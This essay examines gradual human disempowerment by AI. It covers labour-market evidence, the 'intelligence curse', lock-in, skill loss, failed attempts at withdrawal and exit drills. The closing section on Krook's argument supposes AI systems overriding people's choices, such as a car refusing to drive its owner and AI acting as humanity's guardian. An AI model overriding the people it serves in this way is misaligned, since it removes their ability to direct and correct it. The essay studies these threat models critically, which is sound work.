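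Consumer spending has stayed near 70% of GDP despite this decline, so households as a group are evidently spending money from other sources, such as dividends, pensions and government benefits. This is mildly reassuring, though we can't tell from it which households are doing the spending.

The clearest sign of an effect from AI is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, to compare jobs where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with jobs where it can't. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less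 exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The decline was greatest in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced people rose in jobs that rely on know-how learned through practice. This fits the illustration, where people gain as long as they do work that machines can't.

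Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before AI was widely used. Gaps are also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ clearly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

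In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI, and about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement because of it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But graduates who were never hired haven't lost a job, so a survey like this would miss much of the change that the payroll data suggest.

### Paid projects and Epoch's own work

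AI's ability to do whole pieces of paid work is rising much faster than employment is falling. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

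That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. The best agent still fell short on more than half the projects. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely and hand over as a finished product, which excludes jobs like calming a patient or repairing a boiler.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

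An employer who gets 82% of a good report still needs someone who can see what is missing. By the illustration's logic, that person's pay could rise as long as AI can't do this part of the job. Epoch's test shows that people were still needed for this kind of work in late 2026, but the Remote Labor Index has risen so fast that the test is weak evidence of how long they will be needed.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

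A government can have selfish reasons to treat people well. Suppose a school place costs it $100,000 and raises the pupil's lifetime tax payments by $150,000. Even a government that cares only about money will build the school. If AI does most of the work and the pupil will pay only $20,000 more in tax, then only a government that cares about the child will build it. (These numbers are invented too.)

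Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make states more responsive to the people who supplied them. They add that when South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies, they needed educated workers and invested in schooling, which helped turn them into democracies about two generations later.

Military technology may have had similar effects. Drago and Laine describe the argument that bronze weapons, effective but scarce, let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. If autonomous weapons replace soldiers, power could again depend on owning expensive equipment.

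Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. A government that orders its troops to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey, partly because their relatives may be in the crowd. A tax inspector or judge can apply a bad law leniently. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this restraint, both by replacing the people who might refuse and by helping governments detect unrest before it spreads. A government would then risk less by restricting people's rights.

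However, being needed has never been enough to protect people. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers and used violence to stop them from withholding their work. People have implicit influence only if they can bear the consequences of refusing. Not all political rights come from bargaining, either. Drago and Laine accept that Enlightenment ideas mattered, though they think those ideas spread as widely as they did because free and educated societies were also good at competing with others. If ideas and institutions have more independent influence than Drago and Laine think, democracies could outlast the economic conditions that helped create them.

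### Oil states and the intelligence curse

States funded largely by oil or minerals, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test. Many have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, about 74% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and misrule explain much of this, but Drago and Laine also blame incentives, because a government funded by natural resources has little financial reason to educate people or keep them healthy.

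Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of the resource curse the "intelligence curse" and expect it to be stronger. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, while AI and robots could eventually do all three. Oil also runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to prepare for losing that revenue.

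People fare very differently in different rentier states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for decades took power. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the wealth.

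The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that oil-rich rulers tend to keep the money unless a credible threat of revolt makes them fear for their survival, in which case they build hospitals and schools. On this account, Omanis benefited because they could still revolt, even though the state hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine think AI would remove this protection too, since a government with constant surveillance and cheap armed drones would have little to fear from a revolt. If they are right, people would be in most danger where AI replaced both workers and soldiers.

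Norway is the best counterexample. It has a sovereign wealth fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and is still a democracy. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Political scientists also dispute how much oil harms democracy in general. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not usually make them less democratic.

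Drago and Laine reply that Norway is hard to copy because it had honest officials, working courts and a critical press before it found oil. That is a good reason to worry about countries that lack them. But Canada, Japan and Sweden would have institutions much more like Norway's than Congo's when advanced AI arrives.

A better reply is that Norway still needs its people. Oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and people staff its hospitals, police and army. Norway shows that a democracy can survive when it needs its taxpayers less, but no state has yet reached the point of hardly needing its people at all, so we don't know what would happen then.

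Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and they think the intelligence curse is taking hold when revenues start to look like an oil state's. This would be a useful measure of how far governments still depend on workers, but a poor one of how people are faring. Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, nearly the same share as Norway gets from oil, yet Norwegians are far better off.

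### Reserving some work for people

A society could reserve certain jobs for people even when AI can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic" jobs and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing. In the illustration, this would mean reserving ten tasks for people by law and building more than 9,000 hours of machine capacity to do the rest. Keeping soldiers, police and judges human would also preserve people's ability to refuse orders, which government payments cannot replace.

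Drago and Laine object that wanting human workers doesn't ensure that anyone will pay for them. Parents may always want human teachers, but a government with no economic use for educated adults has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay for private ones. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can benefit workers considerably, but only by giving up a growing share of output. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder firms will try to get around it and the more a country loses to rivals without one.

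### Owning the machines

Wages matter less to people who own the machines that replace their labor. When the illustration goes from 80 automated tasks to 90, wages fall from 50 units to 10, but the machines' owners receive 45. If every worker owned an equal share of the machines, workers would together receive 55 units, 5 more than before. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns widely. Norway's sovereign wealth fund does something similar with oil revenue.

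Most people would need to get their share before their wages fell, because afterwards they would have little money to buy it. They would also have to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to hold on to power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a better argument for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment, since many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after they stopped running the country.

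Owning shares would also replace only part of what people would lose. A worker can walk out, but a shareholder with a tiny stake in each of a thousand companies can do little more than collect dividends. Those dividends depend on courts and a government that will defend small owners against much more powerful ones.

### Taxes and votes

People who lose their jobs could still vote to tax the machines. In the illustration with 90 automated tasks, the government would have to take 89% of what the machines earn to bring people's income back up to 50 units. But if AI could do all 100 tasks and there were ten times as many machines, the machines would earn 450 units and a tax of about 9% would be enough. In a rapidly growing economy, it would therefore be cheap to keep people comfortable. Whether this happens would depend mainly on whether the government had a reason to do it and could tax AI companies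 that threatened to move abroad.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative. If citizens depend on the government's payments instead, the government gains leverage over them and they lose a means of resisting it. They would rely on elections just as the government's other reasons to respect them weakened. Drago and Laine add that a country that spent heavily on a universal income could fall behind rivals that put the money into AI. A 9% tax would be a modest handicap, though a government at war might still see it as money for weapons.

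Pensioners are good evidence that a group without jobs can still have bargaining power through its votes. Most of them don't work or serve in the army, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, but politicians in many democracies hardly dare to cut their pensions. However, pensioners live among workers who have parents on a pension and expect one themselves, and the government needs those workers. So it's less clear that votes would be enough for a whole population without jobs.

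Drago and Laine want to make institutions more democratic and closer to ordinary people as AI grows more powerful, and to favour technologies that keep human work valuable. Timing could matter as much as the choice of remedy. In the illustration, when 80 tasks are automated, a strike by half the workers would halve output, so workers would be in a strong position to demand a permanent share of the machines. But their wages would also be five times as high as when automation began, so many might see no need to demand one.

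## What would make withdrawal impossible

Workers who miss the chance to demand a share of the machines might still hope to give up AI later. Whether they could depends on the obstacles they would face.

Withdrawal is costly when an institution could leave and survive but would lose more than it gained. The hospital in the opening example is in this position, because restoring human triage would take years and more money than it has. Withdrawal is politically blocked when society would gain by leaving, but people with the power to prevent it would lose. That would happen if the health ministry offered to pay for new radiologists, but insurers and the AI supplier persuaded parliament to reject the funding. Dependence is irreversible only if no realistic effort could ever end it, even with plenty of money and political will.

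Evidence that withdrawing from AI would be expensive or politically difficult falls far short of showing that society can no longer refuse it, because a loan can cover the expense and an election can remove the political obstacle.

### A strict definition

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, sets two conditions, that people have lost influence and that they have no realistic means of ever restoring it. It describes the delegation path in four steps: AI systems receive authority over important decisions, people's influence erodes, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and disempowerment becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. If doctors approve every triage decision with a click, that is evidence that AI has received authority and perhaps that the doctors' influence has eroded, but not that they have no realistic way to restore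 it.

The notation separates how much influence people have from whether they can get it back:

- H_agency is the effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong).
- E_agency is the event in which people lose that influence permanently.
- Q_agency is the probability of avoiding E_agency, given some hazardous process such as widespread delegation to AI.

Suppose human influence in one country, H_agency, falls to 0.1 by 2060 and climbs back to 0.6 by 2090. People had little influence for decades, but the loss was not permanent, so E_agency never happened. In another country, H_agency might still be 0.7 because people still run things, while Q_agency, the outlook for their future influence, has already dropped to 0.2 because the last schools that could train their successors are closing. These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure H_agency or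 Q_agency.

A society that hasn't recovered from a loss after 50 years, or any other period, might still recover later. Anyone who claims it never will has to explain what would prevent it.

The same analysis warns against counting only disasters. It splits the total probability of a permanent loss in two:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without C)

Here C is an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, Q_cat is the chance of avoiding permanent loss if C happens, and E is permanent loss, which covers extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Suppose C has a probability of 10% and Q_cat is 80%. The chance of permanent loss through such a catastrophe is then 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of permanent loss without one, the total is 5%, and someone who studied only catastrophes would miss more than half of the risk. Gradual disempowerment can belong entirely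 to the part they miss.

### Components that nobody can remove

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot Eliza, described one source of lock-in in 1976. Once an institution has built a computer into enough of its vital parts, he wrote, the computer "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure" (quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*). He admitted that this was nearly a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that installing a computer can be an irreversible commitment. He thought American society could have survived the post-war period without computers, but government and business adopted them so eagerly that computers became essential to the society they had helped to shape.

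A bank that handles a hundred million card payments a day could not continue in its current form without computers, because clerks could not process that many payments. It could survive as a different kind of bank, with fewer payments and more branches, though its customers would hate the change.

In the hospital, the triage agent's scores might feed the agent that assigns beds, which in turn sets the staff rota, and the insurer might use the same scores to approve payments. Switching off the triage agent may then halt the other systems or leave them running on its old scores. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. To stop the process, someone must notice the problem, trace it to its source, have the authority to act and be able to isolate the faulty part while keeping essential services running. An organisation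 may be unable to switch a system off in practice even when it has the legal right and physical access to do so.

In The Technium's *The Machine That Made Us*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly replied to Weizenbaum by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, and it was still true. Printing and writing both became indispensable and changed society irreversibly, and Kelly thinks people are better off for it. He concludes that being indispensable is not in itself a reason to worry about AI.

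Kelly is right about that, but printing also spread the skills people would have needed to replace it. As books became more common, more people learned to read, write and keep records. AI could instead erode the skills needed to replace it, if it takes over the work through which people learn them. Whether a society can withdraw from a technology depends on whether the technology weakens people's ability to manage without it.

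### Increasing returns

A technology can also be hard to leave because it improves as more people use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that this can lead an economy to settle on an inferior technology even when every user chooses sensibly. The table applies payoffs from his model, as reproduced in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, to an invented choice between two kinds of medical AI.

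| Hospitals already using it | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from AI that works alone | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from AI built to work with radiologists | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first hospital can get a payoff of 10 from AI that works alone or 4 from AI built to work with radiologists, so it buys the AI that works alone. The second hospital faces almost the same choice and does the same. Because no hospital buys the AI built to work with radiologists, its payoff stays at 4. After 90 hospitals have chosen, the next one gets 19, but it could have had 31 if the others had all bought the AI built to work with radiologists. A single hospital that switched now would drop from 19 to 4.

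The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can see such traps coming. They argue that if a better outcome is worth the cost of reaching it, somebody can profit by bringing it about, and if it isn't, staying put is the best choice available. In the example, the company that makes AI for radiologists could sell it below cost to the first 30 hospitals and recover the money later.

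Their strongest evidence concerns the QWERTY keyboard, the textbook case of lock-in. They found that the experiments supporting the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at only 2% to 6%. Railways show that a locked-in standard can change when everyone switches together. In 1886, companies across the American South moved one rail on roughly 11,500 miles of track over about two days so that their trains could run on northern lines.

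Puffert replies that people often lack the foresight this argument needs. A market can settle on one technology before anyone knows how well the alternatives would have worked. Arthur found that expectations about what others will choose can even strengthen lock-in. A student who avoids radiology because she expects AI to take over is acting on such an expectation.

Liebowitz and Margolis also assume that someone can profit from the better outcome. A company can sell a better keyboard, but it's less obvious who would profit from preserving a society's ability to do without AI. Their objection is therefore stronger against the claim that society could get stuck with the worse of two AI products than against the claim that it could become dependent on AI in general.

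### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, explained in 1980 why people tend to act late. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is visible, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). In the hospital's first year with its triage agent, the board could have gone back to human triage in a week, but it had no reason to because the supplier had not yet tuned the agent to minimize cost.

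Collingridge thought withdrawal could become very difficult, but that people could make it easier. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers constantly cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies. Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that tolerate mistakes, and prefer many small units to a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure. AI development has mostly gone the other way, towards enormous data centres and a few very large models.

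### Suppliers and beneficiaries

A society that depends on AI also depends on the companies that supply it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have roughly 60% of the world market for cloud computing, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on. A supplier this dominant can raise prices or change a model's behaviour, and its customers have few alternatives. Data centres also make withdrawal harder. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, points out that long-lived, expensive assets are hard to abandon once companies have built them and organised supply chains around them.

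Concentration can make withdrawal easier in one respect, because a government that wants to restrict AI has only a few companies to regulate. But those companies can afford to resist, and engineers who have spent their careers on these systems and shareholders in hospitals also gain from keeping them. These groups know what they would lose, while the benefits of withdrawal may be spread thinly over millions of patients, most of whom will never know that a human doctor would have treated them differently.

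Governments can benefit from automated systems too. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to demand repayment of welfare benefits, and ministers had counted the expected savings in the budget. Complaints about false debts reached the national press around the start of 2017, but the government kept using the method until late 2019, when it faced defeat in court.

Sharing the wealth from AI, one of the remedies for lost wages, could strengthen this obstacle. If every citizen lived on dividends from AI companies, they would all have a reason to vote against switching the machines off, even though they would have more money to pay for a withdrawal.

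### When leaving stops paying

The cost of leaving an AI system can trap an institution into keeping it. Suppose a system saves an institution $20 million a year, then also starts causing $25 million a year in harm. Leaving would gain the institution $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years. But rebuilding human capacity costs $10 million for each year the institution has used the system, because staff keep retiring and nobody replaces them. After more than five years of use, leaving therefore costs more than it would gain over those ten years. If the institution had maintained a fallback for $3 million a year, the cost of leaving would have stayed at $10 million.

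| Years of use when harm starts | Cost of leaving, no fallback | Net gain over ten years | Cost of leaving, with fallback | Net gain over ten years | Already spent on fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 6 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 12 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| 8 | 80 | −30 | 10 | 40 | 24 |
| 15 | 150 | −100 | 10 | 40 | 45 |

Withdrawing from AI is always worthwhile if a fallback exists, but without one it is worthwhile only before year five. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the growing cost as "capability debt," in which an institution gets its savings immediately while people gradually lose the ability to maintain its systems.

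The board may still have good reason to let the fallback go, because it must pay for it without knowing whether the harm will ever start. If the harm starts after eight years, the fallback will have cost 24 and allowed a gain of 40, leaving the institution 16 better off. But if the board puts the chance of harm at one in three, the fallback is worth about 13 on average, less than the 24 it costs. The chance would have to exceed 60% for the fallback to be worth keeping. If the harm starts after more than 13 years, the fallback will have cost more than it saves.

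The board may also ignore harm that doesn't appear in its accounts. If half of the 25 falls on patients who never complain or sue, the accounts show 12.5 of harm against 20 of savings, and the board has no reason to withdraw. A law that made the institution pay for the other half would give it a reason, provided withdrawal was still cheap.

These results depend heavily on looking only ten years ahead. After eight years without a fallback, leaving costs 80 and gains 5 a year, so recovering the cost takes 16 years. Most boards don't plan that far ahead, but a country can. A finite cost can therefore make withdrawal unattractive for a generation without making it impossible.

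The example leaves out a serious problem: everyone may want to stop using AI at once. One hospital can hire radiologists from its neighbours at a known cost, but if every hospital needs them in the same year, the cost rises sharply, and there may be too few experts left to train new ones.

### Can people relearn a lost skill?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to show mathematically that dependence can become practically irreversible. Their model follows people's skill, written here as S, and the share of tasks they delegate, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at this rate:

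rate of change of S = α(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − D) − βSD

The first part of the first equation is learning, at speed α. People learn by doing tasks themselves, so learning stops when delegation, D, reaches 1. They learn faster when they already have some skill, because they can build on it and teach each other. The small number ε, set at 0.01, represents what people with no skill could learn through education. The second part is forgetting, which gets faster as people delegate more. In the second equation, delegation rises whenever the AI is more capable than the people. As their skill falls, the gap widens and they delegate more.

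In simulations, people's average skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's ability is below 0.80 on the same scale, but collapses to 0.16 when the AI's ability reaches 0.90. The threshold is about 0.85, which Park and colleagues call a hypothesis that long-term studies still have to test. They used studies of students, endoscopists, drivers and pilots to estimate how quickly people forget, but none of those studies observed a collapse.

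They also write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The equation supports this only if people learn extremely slowly. If skill is zero and people stop using AI completely, so that D is 0, learning starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns, and people regain half of their full skill after about 4.6/α years. If α is 0.5 a year, that takes about nine years. The researchers fitted an α of 0.013 to international school mathematics scores, which gives about 350 years if read as a yearly rate, but those scores are a questionable guide to how fast a motivated country could train radiologists.

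In the researchers' own test, reducing ε to one twenty-fifth of its value made recovery take only 2.8 times as long. The trap in the model comes mainly from people continuing to delegate while a better AI is available. A society could escape if everyone stopped delegating at the same time and accepted worse results for years, so escape is mostly a problem of cooperation.

A lost skill is easier to recover while some people can still teach it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006 and started again in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. The skill was small, merchant officers had kept learning it, and the textbooks still existed. A society that had delegated nearly everything to AI would not have those advantages in every profession.

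### How safeguards could disable one another

A society has more options than a single hospital. If hospitals can't afford to stop using AI, parliament can pay them to, and if parliament refuses, voters can replace it. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why the economy, culture and the state might fail to correct one another.

Companies, governments and the public can influence one another for any purpose. Voters can restrain companies, but companies can use the same channels to influence voters. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

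Another obstacle is that solving a problem in one part of society can create one in another, as when payments to people without jobs leave them dependent on the state. If the state also protects culture by regulating what AI systems write and recommend, it gains power over what citizens read about the state. Giving citizens more direct control of government would reduce that danger, but it would also make government more vulnerable to any influence AI had had on public opinion.

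Finally, the same incentives apply everywhere at once, and people can act on them without a shared plan. AI companies resist regulation to protect future profits, states race each other for military advantage, and some people with AI partners campaign to make such relationships respectable.

Suppose a member of parliament proposes that every hospital must keep enough radiologists to work without AI. Hospital companies run advertisements warning that they will have to close wards. Voters ask their AI assistants whether the bill is sensible, and the assistants accurately report that AI makes fewer mistakes. The health ministry uses AI to estimate costs and has too few analysts left to produce an independent estimate. The bill fails without anyone breaking a law or telling a lie. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral,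 in which institutions with less human capacity delegate more and so lose still more capacity, while people continue to vote and pass budgets. The paper asserts that the spiral ends in a stable state but does not measure any part of it.

The tobacco example also supports the opposite conclusion. More than 40% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, and only about one in nine does now. Researchers, courts and health officials beat a rich industry because it never controlled all of them, though millions of people died first. For mutual reinforcement to make withdrawal impossible, AI would have to weaken nearly every independent source of resistance at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen, but their historical examples are of harms that people later reduced or ended.

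### Accumulating harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another way to reach irreversibility, in which "accumulative" harms leave society unable to recover from a shock it could once have survived.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust almost everything they see. Household devices have become entry points for criminals, governments watch their citizens constantly, and rival blocs have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official announcements ignore instructions that might have restored order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

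Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which AI may work very well, and people can't withdraw from it because everything runs smoothly without them. Kasirzadeh fears one in which the systems fail and nothing is left to replace them. A fallback would give people the means to refuse AI in the first case and keep them fed and warm in the second.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild. The same connections helped companies deliver vaccines within a year. By the standard of the failure-mode analysis, she describes an enormous catastrophe but doesn't show that it would be permanent. *Why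 do we need social singularity?* adds that she, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse.

### Outages

Outages show what happens when a system that many people depend on stops working. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, games, messaging services and some British government websites for much of the day. On 18 November an oversized configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic, made ChatGPT, X and many other sites unavailable for hours. In each case one error affected thousands of organisations, as critics of concentration had warned, but engineers fixed it within a day.

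Ireland's national health service faced a longer test in May 2021, when criminals attacked its computers. Hospitals worked on paper for weeks and cancelled many appointments, and restoring all the systems took about four months. Patients suffered, but the health service kept going because its staff could still diagnose and treat people without computers.

None of these incidents was a withdrawal from AI. Doctors in Ireland lost their records but could still use their own judgement, whereas a hospital that had delegated diagnosis to AI would have lost both. An organisation can also get through an outage by postponing work, but it can't do that for ever. However, outages happen without warning, while a planned withdrawal could be spread over ten years, starting with the easiest tasks.

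### Institutions that changed their minds

Several institutions have dropped automated systems. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm four days after results came out. It could act this quickly because the teachers' grades were already on file. But universities had already given away many places based on the algorithm's grades, and had to find room for extra students.

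Poland's government stopped scoring unemployed people after five years, and clerks were still there to do the work. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. This was easy because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

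When the American military replaced Anthropic in the Maven targeting system, it showed that it could leave a supplier, even for software it was using in a war, but it became no less dependent on AI. Much of what people describe as keeping an exit open likewise preserves only the ability to change suppliers.

These cases are good evidence that an institution can stop using an automated system after adopting it, but weak evidence that a society deeply dependent on AI could do the same, because each institution left early or could draw on human skill that still existed elsewhere. Nobody has yet tried to withdraw from AI in a field where almost no one could still do the work.

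### Keeping a way out

The most direct remedy is to practise. In an exit drill, an institution does its real work without its AI systems for a set time. Park and colleagues simulated this kind of practice for an AI with an ability of 0.90. Without required practice, average skill settled at 0.159. One AI-free day in five raised it to 0.305, and two days in five to 0.528. The researchers emphasise that one day in five preserves 92% more skill, but it would still leave people with less than a third of their full ability. If the model is roughly right, an annual drill would be far too little to maintain skill, though it could still reveal practical problems such as a lack of paper forms.

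Aviation has the most experience with this. The US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Research that Park and colleagues cite found that pilots kept their hand-flying skills fairly well, but 38% to 44% failed basic tests of situational awareness, such as keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. A hospital could make the same mistake by having radiologists practise reading scans but never deciding which patients need one.

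Airlines also have advantages that most institutions lack. A crash is public, regulators can ground a fleet, and every airline faces similar rules, so none loses customers by training its pilots properly. Hospitals or banks would need a comparable rule that applied to all of them, for the same reason the two scan firms needed a liability charge.

Using several suppliers protects an institution from a price rise or a sudden ban, as the Pentagon's switch showed. It gives less protection against a shared fault, because three AI models may run in the same data centre, on the same make of chip, after training on much the same text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that safeguards which look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure, so counting them is a poor measure of safety. Collingridge's preference for small units suggests going further and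 having some hospitals in each region work mainly without AI. They would train staff for the others and show what human medicine can still do, though their patients would be somewhat worse off.

A legislature could also permit an agency to use AI for a particular task, such as deciding benefit claims, and have that permission expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of the system would then have to win a vote to keep it, instead of just blocking a vote to end it. The expiry date should apply to the permission and not to any rule requiring human staff, because the agency could more easily become dependent on AI once that rule lapsed.

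American surveillance law suggests that expiry dates only sometimes end a government power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time after officials argued that they could not do without it. But Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records, lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to agree on an extension.

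An agency that has dismissed its human staff can truthfully argue that it cannot do its work without its AI system. Legislators could prevent this by renewing an agency's permission to use AI only if it had recently handled real cases without AI for a month. An agency that failed would have to rebuild its staff before the next vote, while there were still people who could train them.

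## Whether a comfortable dependence would be a catastrophe

Practising without AI and keeping human staff in reserve would cost money for ever, and in medicine some patients might die as a result. A society that expected AI to go wrong would have an obvious reason to do both anyway. But suppose AI never goes wrong. The hospital's triage agent treats everyone fairly, every other system is just as benevolent, and people live to 120 in good health with no need to work. They have no complaints about how their society is run, though they can no longer change who or what is in charge.

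Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, thinks a comfortable dependence on AI would still be a catastrophe. Some people who build AI think it may be the best outcome available.

### Krook's argument

The AI systems in Krook's argument act in humanity's best interests, but people still lose their autonomy, meaning the capacity to set the course of their own lives without external control. He starts from four premises:

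1. People have autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing it.
2. AI will become better than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it is irrational to decide for oneself and get a worse result.
4. Once AI systems make important decisions, institutions will resist letting people make them.

The second premise is easier to accept now than when Krook wrote in early 2025. His argument requires only that AI's advice usually be better than people's own judgement, although he also cites speculation that AI could become infinitely intelligent.

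To support the third premise, Krook points out that people already hand over choices they find tiring. The dating company Bumble, for instance, has explored letting users' chatbots date each other to see who is compatible. He expects people to do the same with careers and votes as AI improves. Everyone would then have to choose between following the AI to a better life and keeping their freedom but doing worse.

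The fourth premise rules out the second option. Krook imagines a car whose software must prevent harm. On a wet night, the car refuses to drive its owner to a best friend's birthday party. The refusal would be hard to fault on safety grounds. An insurer could apply the same reasoning to someone who insisted on choosing their own medical treatment, and it isn't clear where this would stop.

Krook compares the result to an American conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian the power to make an adult's decisions. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, even while she performed on world tours. Krook argues that AI would put all of humanity in this position, and that the arrangement would be "entirely justified" because people would make worse decisions than AI.

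But courts don't appoint a guardian just because someone else would decide better. A good accountant could manage most people's savings better than they do, but no judge would hand them over for that reason. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that a person is unable to decide. So the comparison with guardianship works only if people lose the ability to run their own lives, not if they merely fall behind AI. Krook expects this loss, but the experiments on skill so far cover much narrower abilities.

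Spears's case is also a poor model of kind guardianship, because much of what is disturbing about it is how she was treated. She reportedly had to keep a contraceptive device against her will. But the case does show why an outside authority matters, since a judge had the power to end the arrangement and did so in November 2021. If AI systems were the guardians of all humanity, there might be no outside authority to appeal to.

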